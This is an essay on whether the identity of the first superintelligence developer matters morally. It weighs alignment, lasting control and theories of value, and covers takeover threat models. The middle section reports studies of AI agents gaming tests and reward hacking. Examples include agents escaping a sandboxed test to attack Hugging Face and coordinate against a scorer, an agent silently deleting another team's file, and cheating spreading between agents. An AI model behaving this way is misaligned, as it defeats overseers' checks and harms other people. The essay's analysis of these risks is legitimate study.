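# Does it matter morally who develops superintelligence first?

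## What the question asks

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in Elektor Magazine's *OpenAI*, similarly defines it as a mind whose "cognitive performance" far exceeds that of humans in nearly every field that matters. For example, such a system would find proofs that the best mathematicians miss and negotiate better than the best diplomats. Several companies are openly trying to build one. The first developer is the company, state or small group that succeeds before everyone else. People who think about AI disagree sharply over whether it matters morally who that is.

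In a simplified example, two developers are close to superintelligence. One has well-intentioned leaders who want to do good for all, and the other has malicious leaders who want other people to suffer or live in degradation. Either developer could finish first, in 2030 or in 2035, and the loser never catches up. The disagreement is about which of these four cases an ethical theory should prefer, and by how much.

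Choosing between a well-intentioned developer and a malicious one seems to need no theory if both would build superintelligence in the same year. The choice is harder when the dates also differ. Anyone choosing between the well-intentioned developer in 2030 and the malicious one in 2035 has to know how much safety five more years would add and how much the people who die waiting would lose. Even the same-year comparison is uncertain, because it assumes that developers get what they want from the system they build.

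Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex essay *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) implies that it matters a great deal who develops superintelligence first, mainly because developers differ in how careful they are, and hardly at all because they differ in their aims. He wrote it just after OpenAI announced its founding. The journalist Steven Levy had asked OpenAI's co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, whether giving AI away would empower some Dr. Evil. Alexander replied that if anyone had usable control over the first superintelligence, even Dr. Evil, that would be more than we have any right to expect. He worried about a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI for as long as it takes, and Dr. Amoral, who just wants to be first. Dr. Amoral need not wish anyone harm, but he skips the testing, finishes sooner, and ends up with an AI that has no concern for humans. Alexander probably underestimates the danger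 from Dr. Evil, though. Even if it would be surprising for anyone to control a superintelligence, it is not obvious that one that obeys a sadist is better than human extinction.

Saying how much better one future is than another requires a scale. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, constructs one in a standard way, with extinction at 0 and the best future humanity could feasibly reach at 1. A future has value 0.5 if it is as good as a coin-flip between those two, and 0.9 if it is as good as a 90% chance of the best future and a 10% chance of extinction. This works for any ethical view that consistently ranks all gambles (technically, one that satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms), including some non-consequentialist views.

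The same reasoning gives a negative value to a future worse than extinction. Suppose extinction is exactly as good as a gamble with probability *p* of the best future and 1 − *p* of the malicious developer's future. The malicious developer's future then has the value −*p*/(1 − *p*). That is −1 if a 50% chance of the best future is enough to make up for a 50% chance of the malicious developer's, and −9 if it takes a 90% chance to make up for a 10% chance. So two people can rank the four cases in the same order and still disagree widely about how much they should risk to move from one to another.

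### Consequences, legitimacy and loyalty

The most obvious reason to care who develops superintelligence first is that different developers may bring about different futures. One company might use its AI to cure diseases everywhere, while another might use it to keep its owners in power.

But some people object to a developer whatever future it would bring, because nobody asked the rest of humanity. When OpenAI launched with the aim of benefiting everyone, the philosopher Patrick Lin wondered "who gets to define what the good outcome is", in a remark that Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What Will It Take to Build Virtuous AI?* (2015) reproduces. The worry here is legitimacy. A company may have no right to decide for everyone, even if it would decide well. A public statement of 2025, whose text appears in Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers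 and artists call for a prohibition*, keeps the two kinds of concern apart. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is a broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably, and also "strong public buy-in". The most careful laboratory in the world, going ahead alone, could meet the safety condition and still fail the other. (One can of course want public buy-in merely because it tends to produce better results, and then it is a concern about consequences after all.)

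People may also want a country or group to win out of loyalty, because it is their own. In *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about the Chinese Communist Party, a supporter of the American side wonders whether that support is "just selfish and downstream of my personal circumstances". A fairly good test is whether the same person, with the same beliefs about what each government would do with the future, would still back the United States after growing up in Chengdu. If so, their reasons are about consequences; if not, they are at least partly about loyalty.

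A view is impartial, in the sense that matters here, if equal interests count equally on it, whoever has them. If it also judges only outcomes, then consequences are the one route by which the developer can matter. The reason is easiest to see in symbols. Write *o* for a possible outcome, *V*(*o*) for its value, and *P*(*o* | *d*) for the chance of that outcome if developer *d* finishes first. The expected value of having *d* finish first is

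Σ *P*(*o* | *d*) × *V*(*o*),

summed over all the possible outcomes. The developer appears only inside the probability. Two developers who offer the same odds of the same futures therefore tie exactly, whatever their charters or flags. To make room for legitimacy one would have to add a term outside the sum, something that counts against *d* no matter what follows. To make room for loyalty one would need a different *V* for each person judging, tilted towards that person's own side.

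The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* distinguishes the claims that exclude these considerations. If rightness depends only on consequences, then breaking a promise is wrong only because of what it leads to, and a developer's lack of any right to decide likewise matters only through its effects. Two further claims rule out loyalty as a separate reason to favor one developer: that a benefit to one person matters as much as a similar benefit to anyone else, and that the better of two outcomes is better from everyone's standpoint (philosophers call this agent-neutrality).

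An impartial person can still care who wins. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) retells a case from William Godwin, who in 1793 imagined a fire from which one could rescue either Archbishop Fénelon, whose writing would improve thousands of lives, or a chambermaid. Godwin would save the archbishop even if the chambermaid were his own mother: "What magic is there, in the pronoun 'my'", he asked, to overturn the truth? He cares very much who is rescued, because of the good Fénelon's books would do. An impartial person can care just as much who develops superintelligence first, for the same sort of reason.

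One can avoid this result by changing what goes into *V*. Some consequentialists count the violation of rights among the bad things in an outcome, so a splendid future that began with one company overruling everyone else would still contain that wrong, and legitimacy would matter again. Others hold, in the words of PhilPapers' *Agent-Neutral and Agent-Relative Consequentialism*, that there is "potentially a different ranking for each agent", so an American and a Chinese citizen could both be right to hope for opposite winners. Thomas Nagel raises a more basic doubt. He grants that everyone's good is equally important from the point of view of the universe, but asks why that point of view should dominate when people decide what to do.

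### Control, risk and value

An AI is aligned to its developer if it pursues what the developer intends, whether or not that is good. A system that faithfully hunts down a dictator's critics is aligned to the dictator. In an AI takeover, an AI seizes control and pursues aims that no human gave it. For example, a program that engineers trained to run factories might end up running the world for its own purposes, and what the engineers wanted would then hardly matter.

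Even a developer whose AI obeys may not shape the future for long. Lasting control requires a lead so large that its holder can settle the long-run future and no rival can later displace them. The literature calls this lead a decisive strategic advantage and the result lock-in. An example of lock-in would be a totalitarian ruler who exists as software, makes unlimited copies, and holds much of the galaxy permanently. By contrast, the United States alone had nuclear weapons after 1945, but according to Slate Star Codex, it mostly failed to press its advantage, the Russians stole the designs, and the monopoly ended.

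Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, such as from a plague that kills everyone, or of a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, such as under a world tyranny that nobody can ever overthrow. A malicious developer with lasting control would therefore be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived, so it is not always coherent to advise reducing existential risk first and worrying later about who develops superintelligence.

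How bad such a loss would be depends on whose welfare counts. On the total view, an outcome is better the greater its sum of welfare, and possible future people count in full. Settling a second planet with as many equally happy people, without making anyone on the first worse off, would therefore double the good. *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that a large fraction of those involved in AI development hold or lean towards an ethics of maximising total wellbeing, and that they might risk human extinction for it. If AIs can have welfare, the total view counts theirs too. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, argues that it then makes little intrinsic difference whether those AIs share human preferences.

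On a person-affecting view, only effects on people who exist now, or who will exist whatever we do, matter morally, so creating new happy people has no moral weight. A cure for ageing that arrives in time for today's eighty-year-olds would be a great good, and leaving a distant galaxy empty would be no loss. Extinction would still be terrible. *The standard case for delaying AI* points out that it would be a disaster for everybody now alive, even if the AIs that replaced humanity were just as valuable.

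People also disagree about how value grows with the size of a civilisation. On a linear view, value grows in proportion to the resources well used, so two flourishing galaxies are worth twice as much as one. On a bounded view, value approaches a ceiling, and a single flourishing solar system might already come close to it. Forethought gives figures that illustrate the difference. Civilisation could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so on a linear view an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible. Someone with that view should prefer a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, to a guaranteed utopia within our solar system. On these numbers, the gamble is worth over a hundred thousand times as much as even the perfect Milky Way. Plenty of people will take this as a reason to distrust linear views. It also shows why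 two people with identical forecasts about two developers can disagree greatly about how much the choice between them matters.

### Caution and competition

The vocabulary of the practical dispute comes from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. In *How to make the best of the most important century?*, a 2021 post on his blog Cold Takes, he contrasted two "frames" for thinking about AI that could automate science and technology.

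In the "caution" frame, the question is how and when people build superintelligence, and the fear is that they will do it too hastily. Karnofsky ranks a takeover by misaligned AI as the worst outcome on his list. The next worst is a world in which rivals with advanced AI race to multiply, expand and perhaps fight before the others do, and much of the galaxy goes to whoever was fastest or least careful. He would much prefer that countries negotiate limits in advance. He thinks it would be best for the world to put off every irreversible step until people had thought for a long time about what they want. Someone who takes this view will try to build trust between the great powers and slow the flow of money into AI research.

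In the "competition" frame the question is by whom. Which governments, companies and people will be making the decisions when the new technologies start to pour out? Here the fear is that an authoritarian regime gets there first, or a government that does not understand the stakes, or a group bent on entrenching its own dominance. The remedy is often to speed up the right country or laboratory, which to someone in the caution frame is close to the worst thing one could do. Scott Alexander later put the reasoning in a sentence, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*: anyone who expects AI to matter enormously should care all the more that free countries reach it before the others do. (He went on to argue that safety rules would make too little difference to the race to matter.)

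The four cases match this only roughly. The Competition case compares the two developers. The Caution case compares 2030 with 2035, but the date is a poor measure of care, since five years of racing may produce less safety than two years of patient work.

Karnofsky worried that the competition frame would prevail for bad reasons: people enjoy helping the good guys beat the bad guys, are overconfident about which are which, and find speeding up a favoured laboratory more exciting and lucrative than restraint. These motives, even if real, would not show that the frame is mistaken, and he put serious weight on both frames. Much of the disagreement between them depends on how hard alignment is. If it is easy, the first developer will get what it wants, and the outcome will depend on what that is. Karnofsky cites an informal survey, sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, in which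 some respondents put the chance that alignment problems would drastically worsen the future below 5% and others above 95%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are at the far end of that range. In *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, a page of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that the virtue of the people who build a superintelligence makes no difference, since its preferences "aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest". Their claim is about engineering. They think that, with anything like modern techniques, nobody will have an obedient superintelligence, but they do not say that a malicious developer who had one would be harmless.

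Karnofsky has publicly held both frames at once. When he recorded 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* in July 2025, he was working at Anthropic, the AI company that his wife co-founded and leads as president, which gives him a large financial stake in its success. He said that he would like AI to move more slowly, but also that Anthropic should care a lot about winning, because too many of its rivals don't want to slow down and would be delighted to see it disappear. He rated humanity's handling of the situation close to 0 out of 10. He wondered both whether AI would take over the world and whether it would be too loyal and "put psychopaths in charge of the universe".

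## How the developer's identity can change the outcome

Suppose a company wants its superintelligence to end poverty everywhere. That goal changes the long-run future only if three conditions hold. The AI has to pursue what the company intends. The company has to keep its lead, because otherwise its rivals will soon have superintelligence too and will follow their own plans. And the rivals have to want something different, because if they would also have ended poverty, the poor gain nothing from this company winning.

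### A formula

Let *a* be the chance that the AI is aligned to its developer. With probability 1 − *a* it isn't, an AI takeover follows, and the future has value *u*. If the AI is aligned, there is a chance *L* that the developer's lead becomes lasting control. The future then has value *v*, which depends on what the developer does with it and on one's theory of value. Otherwise rivals catch up, power stays shared, and the future has some value *s*. The average value of an aligned future is therefore

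*w* = *L* × *v* + (1 − *L*) × *s*,

and the expected value of having this developer finish first is

*a* × *w* + (1 − *a*) × *u*.

This is the same sum of probabilities times values as before, with all possible outcomes sorted into three groups. The sorting is crude. For example, a misaligned AI might be too clumsy to take over, and engineers might switch it off and try again. That case belongs in whichever group the second attempt ends up in.

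Now take two developers with the same *a* and the same *L*, and assume that *u* and *s* don't depend on who wins. The difference between having one finish first and having the other is

*a* × *L* × (*v*₁ − *v*₂).

Because these factors are multiplied, the developer's identity hardly matters if any one of them is close to zero, however large the others are.

Some invented numbers make this concrete. On the scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1, let *u* be 0, *L* 0.5 and *s* 0.4. With lasting control, the better developer would produce a future worth 0.5 and the worse one a future worth 0.1. Then *w* is 0.45 for the better developer and 0.25 for the worse, and the rest depends on *a*:

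| Invented case | *a*, better developer | *a*, worse developer | Expected values | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment almost always fails | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0045 and 0.0025 | 0.002 |
| Alignment usually works | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.405 and 0.225 | 0.18 |
| The better developer is also more careful | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.27 and 0.075 | 0.195 |

When the better developer is also more careful, identity matters slightly more than it does when alignment usually works, even though both developers are much likelier to fail. Slightly over half of the 0.195 comes from care. If both developers had the same aims, with *w* at 0.35 for each, the gap in *a* alone would be worth 0.105. If both had an *a* of 0.45, the gap in aims would be worth 0.09. So a person who has no idea which company's leaders mean well can still have a good reason to prefer one of them. (Care is only a virtue here if *w* is higher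 than *u*. A careful sadist is worse than a careless one.)

One can prefer that a particular developer finish first without wanting it to keep control. With these numbers, the better developer's rule, at 0.5, is better than a shared future, at 0.4. If its rule were worth only 0.3, it would still be far better than the rival's but worse than a shared future, so one should hope that it finishes first and that others catch up.

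### If nobody can align a superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares think that *a* is close to zero for everybody. On the companion site to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that people normally solve problems this hard by trial and error, but that a failed superintelligence would leave nobody to try again. They compare AI researchers unfavourably with the operators of the Chernobyl reactor, who had a machine that physicists understood well and careful safety manuals, which they neglected. AI researchers have no such manuals. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, even a very careful developer would have little knowledge to guide its precautions.

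The developer's identity would still matter slightly. A difference of 0.002 is as good as a 0.2% chance of the best feasible future instead of extinction, and a 0.2% chance of saving everyone now alive would save about 16 million lives in expectation. But other actions could matter far more. Suppose a halt to development gave researchers time to raise *a* from 0.01 to 0.5 for whoever finished first. With an average *w* of 0.35, that would be worth about 0.17, or some 85 times as much as replacing the worse developer with the better one. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the world should halt development, and they think this might not even be very hard once leaders understand the danger.

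Developers may differ in *a* itself, which was Scott Alexander's point about the patient Dr. Good and the hasty Dr. Amoral. But this matters much only if at least one developer has a substantial chance of success. If the careful developer has an *a* of 0.02 and the careless one 0.01, the developer's identity makes a difference of only 0.0065 on the numbers above.

### Whether developers differ in safety

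Nobody can measure *a* directly, since no superintelligence exists. Researchers can measure how often today's AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) cheat to finish a job. This is a distant proxy, but a relevant one, because it shows whether a system does what people intended when a shortcut is available.

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario, in which an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without telling anyone.

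OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, and Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's xAI, in 50.9%. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. The uncertainty on each figure is wide (Claude Opus 5.5, also at 4.1%, has a range of 1.2% to 7.8%), but not nearly wide enough to explain a gap between 1% and 51%.

A company doesn't seem to have one level of safety that it passes on to everything it builds, so we should hesitate to conclude from these results that OpenAI has a high *a* and xAI a low one. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, a bigger gap than the one between Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Within the Gemini 4 family, Hydrogen cheated more than twice as often as Neon. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, over three times the rate of Opus 5.5. The answer to the question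 here therefore depends on which particular model becomes superintelligent and how much of a hurry its developer was in that year.

OpenAI's record shows how quickly this can change. Faisal recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a closed environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer. Five months later, OpenAI had the best score on cheating in Gray Swan's table.

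The order of the top two companies also depends on the test. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gave models a series of hacking exercises in which they had to find a hidden string of characters without breaking the rules. The Chinese technology writer 茄子 (2026) reports in *最新安全评估报告* that OpenAI's three models tried to cheat in 11.4% to 14.1% of runs, and Anthropic's two in 7.8% and 9.1%. These were older models on different tasks, so Anthropic's lead here doesn't contradict the other results, but together the two sets of results are a poor basis for saying which company is safer.

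AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* gives some support to the reply to Yudkowsky and Soares. AISI found no clear trend for cheating to rise or fall with capability, and concluded that how a company trains a model, including how it trains for alignment, has a large effect on how much the model cheats. If cheating depended only on capability, developers could do little about it, and they would all reach superintelligence with about the same problem. But developers choose their training methods, so a more careful developer could have a higher *a*.

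But AISI also found that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat at least some of the time. When researchers asked about it afterwards, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Some considered in their written reasoning whether an action would be cheating, and then went ahead. The measured rates of cheating are lower bounds, since the automated monitor may have missed some cases.

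An agent that behaves well alone may not do so in a group, either. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents from six leading models, which could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone mostly cheated after seeing a teammate do so. Where the record marked the cheat as accepted, 94% of those who saw it cheated too, and even after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. The effect also carried over to new problems with an empty record, where 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing.

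A project to build superintelligence would probably use thousands of agents at once. At a cheating rate of 0.8%, a thousand runs would include about eight cheats, which might be enough for the other agents to learn from. So the large differences between companies in single-agent tests could be much smaller in such a project. But they might persist if the companies with the best agents are also the best at keeping cheats out of the shared record.

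Another way to compare developers is by what they do. For Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, such as how they assess risks and whether they protect whistleblowers. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed. These grades partly reward openness. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), they rest largely on public documents and disclosures, and four of the nine companies, including all three that failed, did not answer the institute's survey. A secretive company could therefore be safer than its grade suggests, though it would be odd for a company that had worked hard on safety to keep quiet about it.

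On existential safety, the category closest to *a*, no company got better than a D+ and six got an F. Reviewers called even the constructive efforts "entirely inadequate". Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain dangers. The Future of Life Institute adds that some of them now make a pause depend on what competitors do. This ties a developer's *a* to its rivals' behaviour, so a careful company in a close race may end up not much more careful than the others.

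Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares can accept all of these results. Testers measure cheating that they can catch, while *a* concerns a system that could outwit them. A company could eliminate cheating on every test anyone can devise and still have an *a* of 0.01. If some developers have a real chance of succeeding, the evidence makes it hard to believe that all developers are equally likely to fail. It is much weaker evidence that any developer has a real chance, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny.

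### If rivals catch up

Even a developer with a perfectly obedient AI may not have much say over the outcome. In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Scott Alexander gives examples of technologies that others copied while the balance of power stayed roughly the same. Thomas Edison may have won the race for electricity, but every developed country now has it, and his descendants don't rule the world. Karl Benz and Henry Ford got rich from cars, and Toyota and Tesla later became just as important. The pioneers of computing were mostly British and American, but chip manufacturing is now centred in Taiwan.

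Alexander thinks AI is more like the stealth bomber than the nuclear bomb. A country without stealth bombers still has planes that are a bit easier to detect, and a developer who is two years behind still has somewhat worse AI. Nuclear weapons were different, in his view, because a country either has them or doesn't. If he is right about AI, *L* in the formula is close to zero and *w* is close to *s*, whoever wins.

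He allows one main exception, a "hard takeoff", in which an AI improves its own intelligence so fast that rivals six months behind can never catch up. *L* would then be high, but he doubts that such an AI would still obey anyone, because its developers would have no chance to fix its problems at one level before it jumped far beyond it. Everyone he knew who believed in a fast takeoff also expected disaster. So *a* × *L* is small either way, because *L* is low if rivals can catch up and *a* is low if they can't.

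In the formula, *L* has to be the chance of lasting control given that the AI is aligned. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that gradual progress and a sudden takeoff are equally likely. With gradual progress *a* is 0.8 and *L* is 0.05, and with a sudden takeoff *a* is 0.05 and *L* is 0.9. Averaging *a* and *L* separately gives 0.425 and 0.475, which would make identity worth about 0.08 (with the same values of 0.5 and 0.1 for the two developers' futures). The correct figure is 0.017, because the chance of lasting control given alignment is only 10%.

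I think the weak point of the argument is that it leaves out takeoffs of intermediate speed. A takeoff lasting a year or so might be fast enough to leave rivals behind and slow enough for engineers to fix problems as they came up, especially with AI helping them. If *a* were 0.6 and *L* 0.7 in such a takeoff, the developer's identity would be worth 0.17. How much the first developer matters therefore depends a lot on how likely such a takeoff is.

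When rivals catch up, the first developer's aims also lose more of their importance than its care does. If *L* is zero, two developers with opposite aims and the same *a* lead to equally good outcomes. But if one has an *a* of 0.6 and the other 0.3, the careful one is still better by 0.12, because humanity is more likely to survive to share power. Part of this advantage may be temporary, because a careless rival that catches up a year later could still lose control of its own AI. If that happened half the time and left nothing of value, *s* would fall from 0.4 to 0.2 and the careful developer's advantage from 0.12 to 0.06.

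### How large the leads are

In recent years, rival AI developers have caught up quickly. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into a single capability index, found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In early 2026, it estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were four months behind the best closed ones. If that pattern held for superintelligence, anyone with enough hardware could have something like the first developer's system within half a year.

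Estimates of the gap in months are imprecise. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, points out that companies release models only every few weeks or months, so a trailing company's model rarely matches an earlier leading model's score exactly. The estimate therefore depends on whether one compares it with the leading model scoring just above it, the one scoring just below it, or uses smooth curves fitted to both sides' scores. In Epoch AI's figures, for example, the four-month gap for open-weight models corresponded to 8 points on its index, but at the rate of 14 points a year that the group has measured since late 2024, gaining 8 points would take about seven months.

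China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that Chinese models were within about 3% of American ones in performance, the smallest gap on record. A small percentage gap doesn't necessarily mean a short lead in time. If the last few points on a test are the hardest, a 3% gap could take as long to close as a 20% gap did a few years earlier. These comparisons also use only models that companies have released, so a developer that keeps its best system to itself could be further ahead than anyone outside knows.

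Whether a lead of several months could become permanent depends mostly on recursive self-improvement, in which AIs take over AI research and each generation builds a better one. The argument for a sudden jump is that these AIs could work much faster than people and that a company could run many copies of them. If this made progress ten times faster, a seven-month lead would be equivalent to almost six years of progress at today's pace. The follower would speed up too, but seven months later.

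Alexander was sceptical of this because computing power often limits research more than ideas do, and a cleverer AI still has to wait for its experiments. The trend so far supports him. Epoch AI found that the best models' scores have risen in a straight line since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before they answer. This is some evidence against a jump, but it is limited because a feedback loop might not show up in the scores until AIs were doing most of the research. By then it might be too late for a rival to respond. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, discussed the question with Epoch AI's Jean-Stanislas Denain in September 2026 and said that they were both very uncertain where things were heading (Lambert 2026, *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*).

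### What a winner would do with the lead

A developer could be far ahead and still lack control. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis in 2025, separates the claim that some possible AI would let a superpower dominate the world from the claim that the United States could actually build it soon enough to matter. He accepts that great power helps but doubts that it is enough. The United States was much stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, yet he counts all three wars as failures. His most extreme example is North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal, where at most a few hundred people live with stone-age technology. They have violently resisted contact, and the outside world has not been able to impose its will on them by morally acceptable means.

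The island is a weak example because nobody has much to gain there. European empires conquered large parts of the world with a far smaller technological advantage. Besides guns, those empires had a high tolerance for moral costs. The argument therefore depends heavily on what counts as an "acceptable moral cost", which makes *L* itself depend on who the developer is.

In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern asks people who want the United States to beat China what it would do after winning. Suppose America has human-level AI a year or two before China does, and China's leaders realise their mistake and start a crash programme. Before China catches up, the United States could use its AI to hack and sabotage the Chinese projects, ask the United Nations to ban them and approve air strikes on the Chinese mainland, license the technology to China to buy it off, or do nothing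 and enjoy a year of rapid economic growth. Gwern suspects that most advocates have not chosen among these options, and that governments would drift into whichever was easiest.

Gwern's precedent is the Manhattan Project. Its leaders set out to beat Hitler to the bomb, and when it became clear that Germany had no serious rival project, they carried on without asking what would come after. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it got the bomb. Gwern says this could in theory have preserved the American monopoly, but was never going to happen. The monopoly lasted about four years, several times longer than the present gap between American and Chinese AI.

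One can object that a superintelligence would think of better options than a human essayist can list. It might disable every rival data centre in an afternoon without hurting anyone. Gwern anticipates this and says that "I'll ask the AGIs" is not a plan if everything the AIs could suggest is a version of something the winner won't do. That seems right about public policy, but it doesn't show that *L* is low, because anyone with a workable plan for stopping all rivals has good reasons not to publish it.

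A decent government would refuse most of the options on Gwern's list that would produce lasting control, but a ruthless one might not. Suppose *L* is 0.2 for the better developer and 0.8 for the worse, with everything else as in the first set of numbers. The better developer's *w* becomes 0.42 and the worse one's 0.16. If *a* is 0.9 for both, identity is now worth 0.23, up from 0.18. Restraint makes the better developer less able to shape the future, but keeping the worse one from winning matters more than before.

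Gwern also asks who "you" are, and why you are so sure that anyone will carry out your exit strategy. The people who build the first superintelligence may not be the ones who decide how to use it, just as Truman, rather than the physicists at Los Alamos, decided to drop the atomic bomb. A government could seize a company's system, or a board could dismiss the founders whose good intentions were the reason to support them.

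## What the total view says about different developers

On the total view, a developer with lasting control is exactly as good as the sum of welfare it brings about, counting everyone who will ever live and subtracting any suffering. That sum depends on how much of the reachable universe the developer uses, and on how much welfare it gets out of each part. Write *r* for the share of resources it uses and *e* for the welfare it gets from them, as a fraction of the most that anyone could get. Then

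*v* = *r* × *e*.

A developer that settles half of the reachable galaxies and gets a tenth of the possible welfare from each scores 0.05. A developer that turns the Earth into a paradise and leaves everything else empty scores almost exactly 0, because *r* is so small.

*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2020) cites an estimate by Nick Bostrom that a civilisation that settled the stars could support at least 10³² human lives of a century each, or 10⁵² similar lives if it ran them as computer simulations. On the total view, a developer with excellent intentions could therefore lose nearly all the possible value by being wrong about whether simulated people have feelings. If simulated people can be happy, but the developer doubts it and settles the stars with biological people instead, it creates 10³² happy lives out of a possible 10⁵², or one in 10²⁰. If simulated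 people feel nothing, but the developer thinks they do, it could run 10⁵² simulated lives and create no value.

### Value as a product of factors

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* argues that even people who mean well can easily make mistakes like this. It describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live in our solar system, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, the Earth is a natural paradise, and animals and digital beings hardly suffer. Most people would probably say this is about as good as things can get.

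But the society could still have a serious flaw that nobody living there noticed. Perhaps its people own digital minds as property, and those minds are much worse off than they could have been. Perhaps its people live rich lives full of friendship and achievement, but only conscious experience matters, and the same resources could have supported far more bliss. Or the society may be too small. For many of these issues there is no safe option. Denying digital minds the vote might be a grave injustice, but granting it might soon give them control of everything, which would be a disaster if human values are distinctively important.

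Forethought suggests that the value of the future may be a product of several such factors, each between 0 and 1. With five factors at 0.9 each, the future is worth 0.9⁵, or about 0.59 of the maximum. With all five at 0.5, it is worth about 0.03. One bad mistake can ruin an otherwise excellent future, since four factors at 0.9 and one at 0.1 give about 0.07. If the five factors are independent and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average future is worth about 0.03, and fewer than one in a thousand futures are worth more than half of the maximum.

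If this is right, a developer's strength on one factor matters most when the other factors are also high. Suppose one developer would score 0.9 on the treatment of digital minds and another 0.1. The difference between them is worth 0.52 if the other four factors are at 0.9, but only 0.05 if they are at 0.5.

The model also suggests that good habits of decision-making may matter more than correct opinions. If a single trait, such as a willingness to listen to critics, determined all five factors, they would rise and fall together. The average future would be worth 1/6 instead of 1/32, even though no factor had improved on average. MacAskill (*Better Futures*, 2025) says we should assume that we have almost no idea what the best futures look like, and that it would be a great mistake to commit to one vision now. A developer who is very confident about the ideal society may therefore be worse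 than one who keeps many options open and lets people argue about them for a long time.

The multiplicative model is only an illustration, and nobody has measured its factors. The essay gives the analogy of a person who has good health, money and friends but suffers from severe depression, and whose life may be far from the best even though only one thing is wrong with it. Many mistakes, however, reduce value only where they occur. If separate groups ran separate galaxies and a tenth of them mistreated their digital minds, roughly a tenth of the value would be at risk. But a developer with lasting control might apply the same policy everywhere, and then a single mistake would reduce the value of every galaxy. The model therefore fits a future controlled by one developer better than one in which many groups share power.

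### Fussy and easygoing views

Forethought calls a future "mostly-great" if it has more than half the value of the best feasible one. It then asks how likely such futures are if humanity survives but people try no harder than they do today to bring about whatever is best. A moral view is "fussy" if it implies that mostly-great futures are very unlikely, say below 1%. The more likely they are on a given view, the more "easygoing" that view is.

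Linear views are fussy because they count a future as mostly great only if it uses most of the reachable galaxies in nearly the best way. The best way might be far better than the second best. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and in one survey over half the respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is weak evidence about what future minds could feel, and Russell was probably exaggerating, as the essay notes. The essay's argument relies more on the huge number of things that a future civilisation could do with matter and energy. If a tiny computer could produce more bliss than a city of happy people, a developer who fills every galaxy with happy cities will achieve only a tiny fraction of the possible value.

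Adopting a bounded view, on which value approaches a ceiling, may not avoid this, because on many such views the ceiling makes no practical difference. Suppose the ceiling applies to the universe as a whole. The universe is probably much larger than the part we can observe and may contain a vast number of alien civilisations, so humanity can add only a tiny amount to the good that already exists. A short enough piece of any smooth curve is nearly straight, so over the range that humanity can affect, twice as many flourishing galaxies would add almost exactly twice as much value, as on a linear view.

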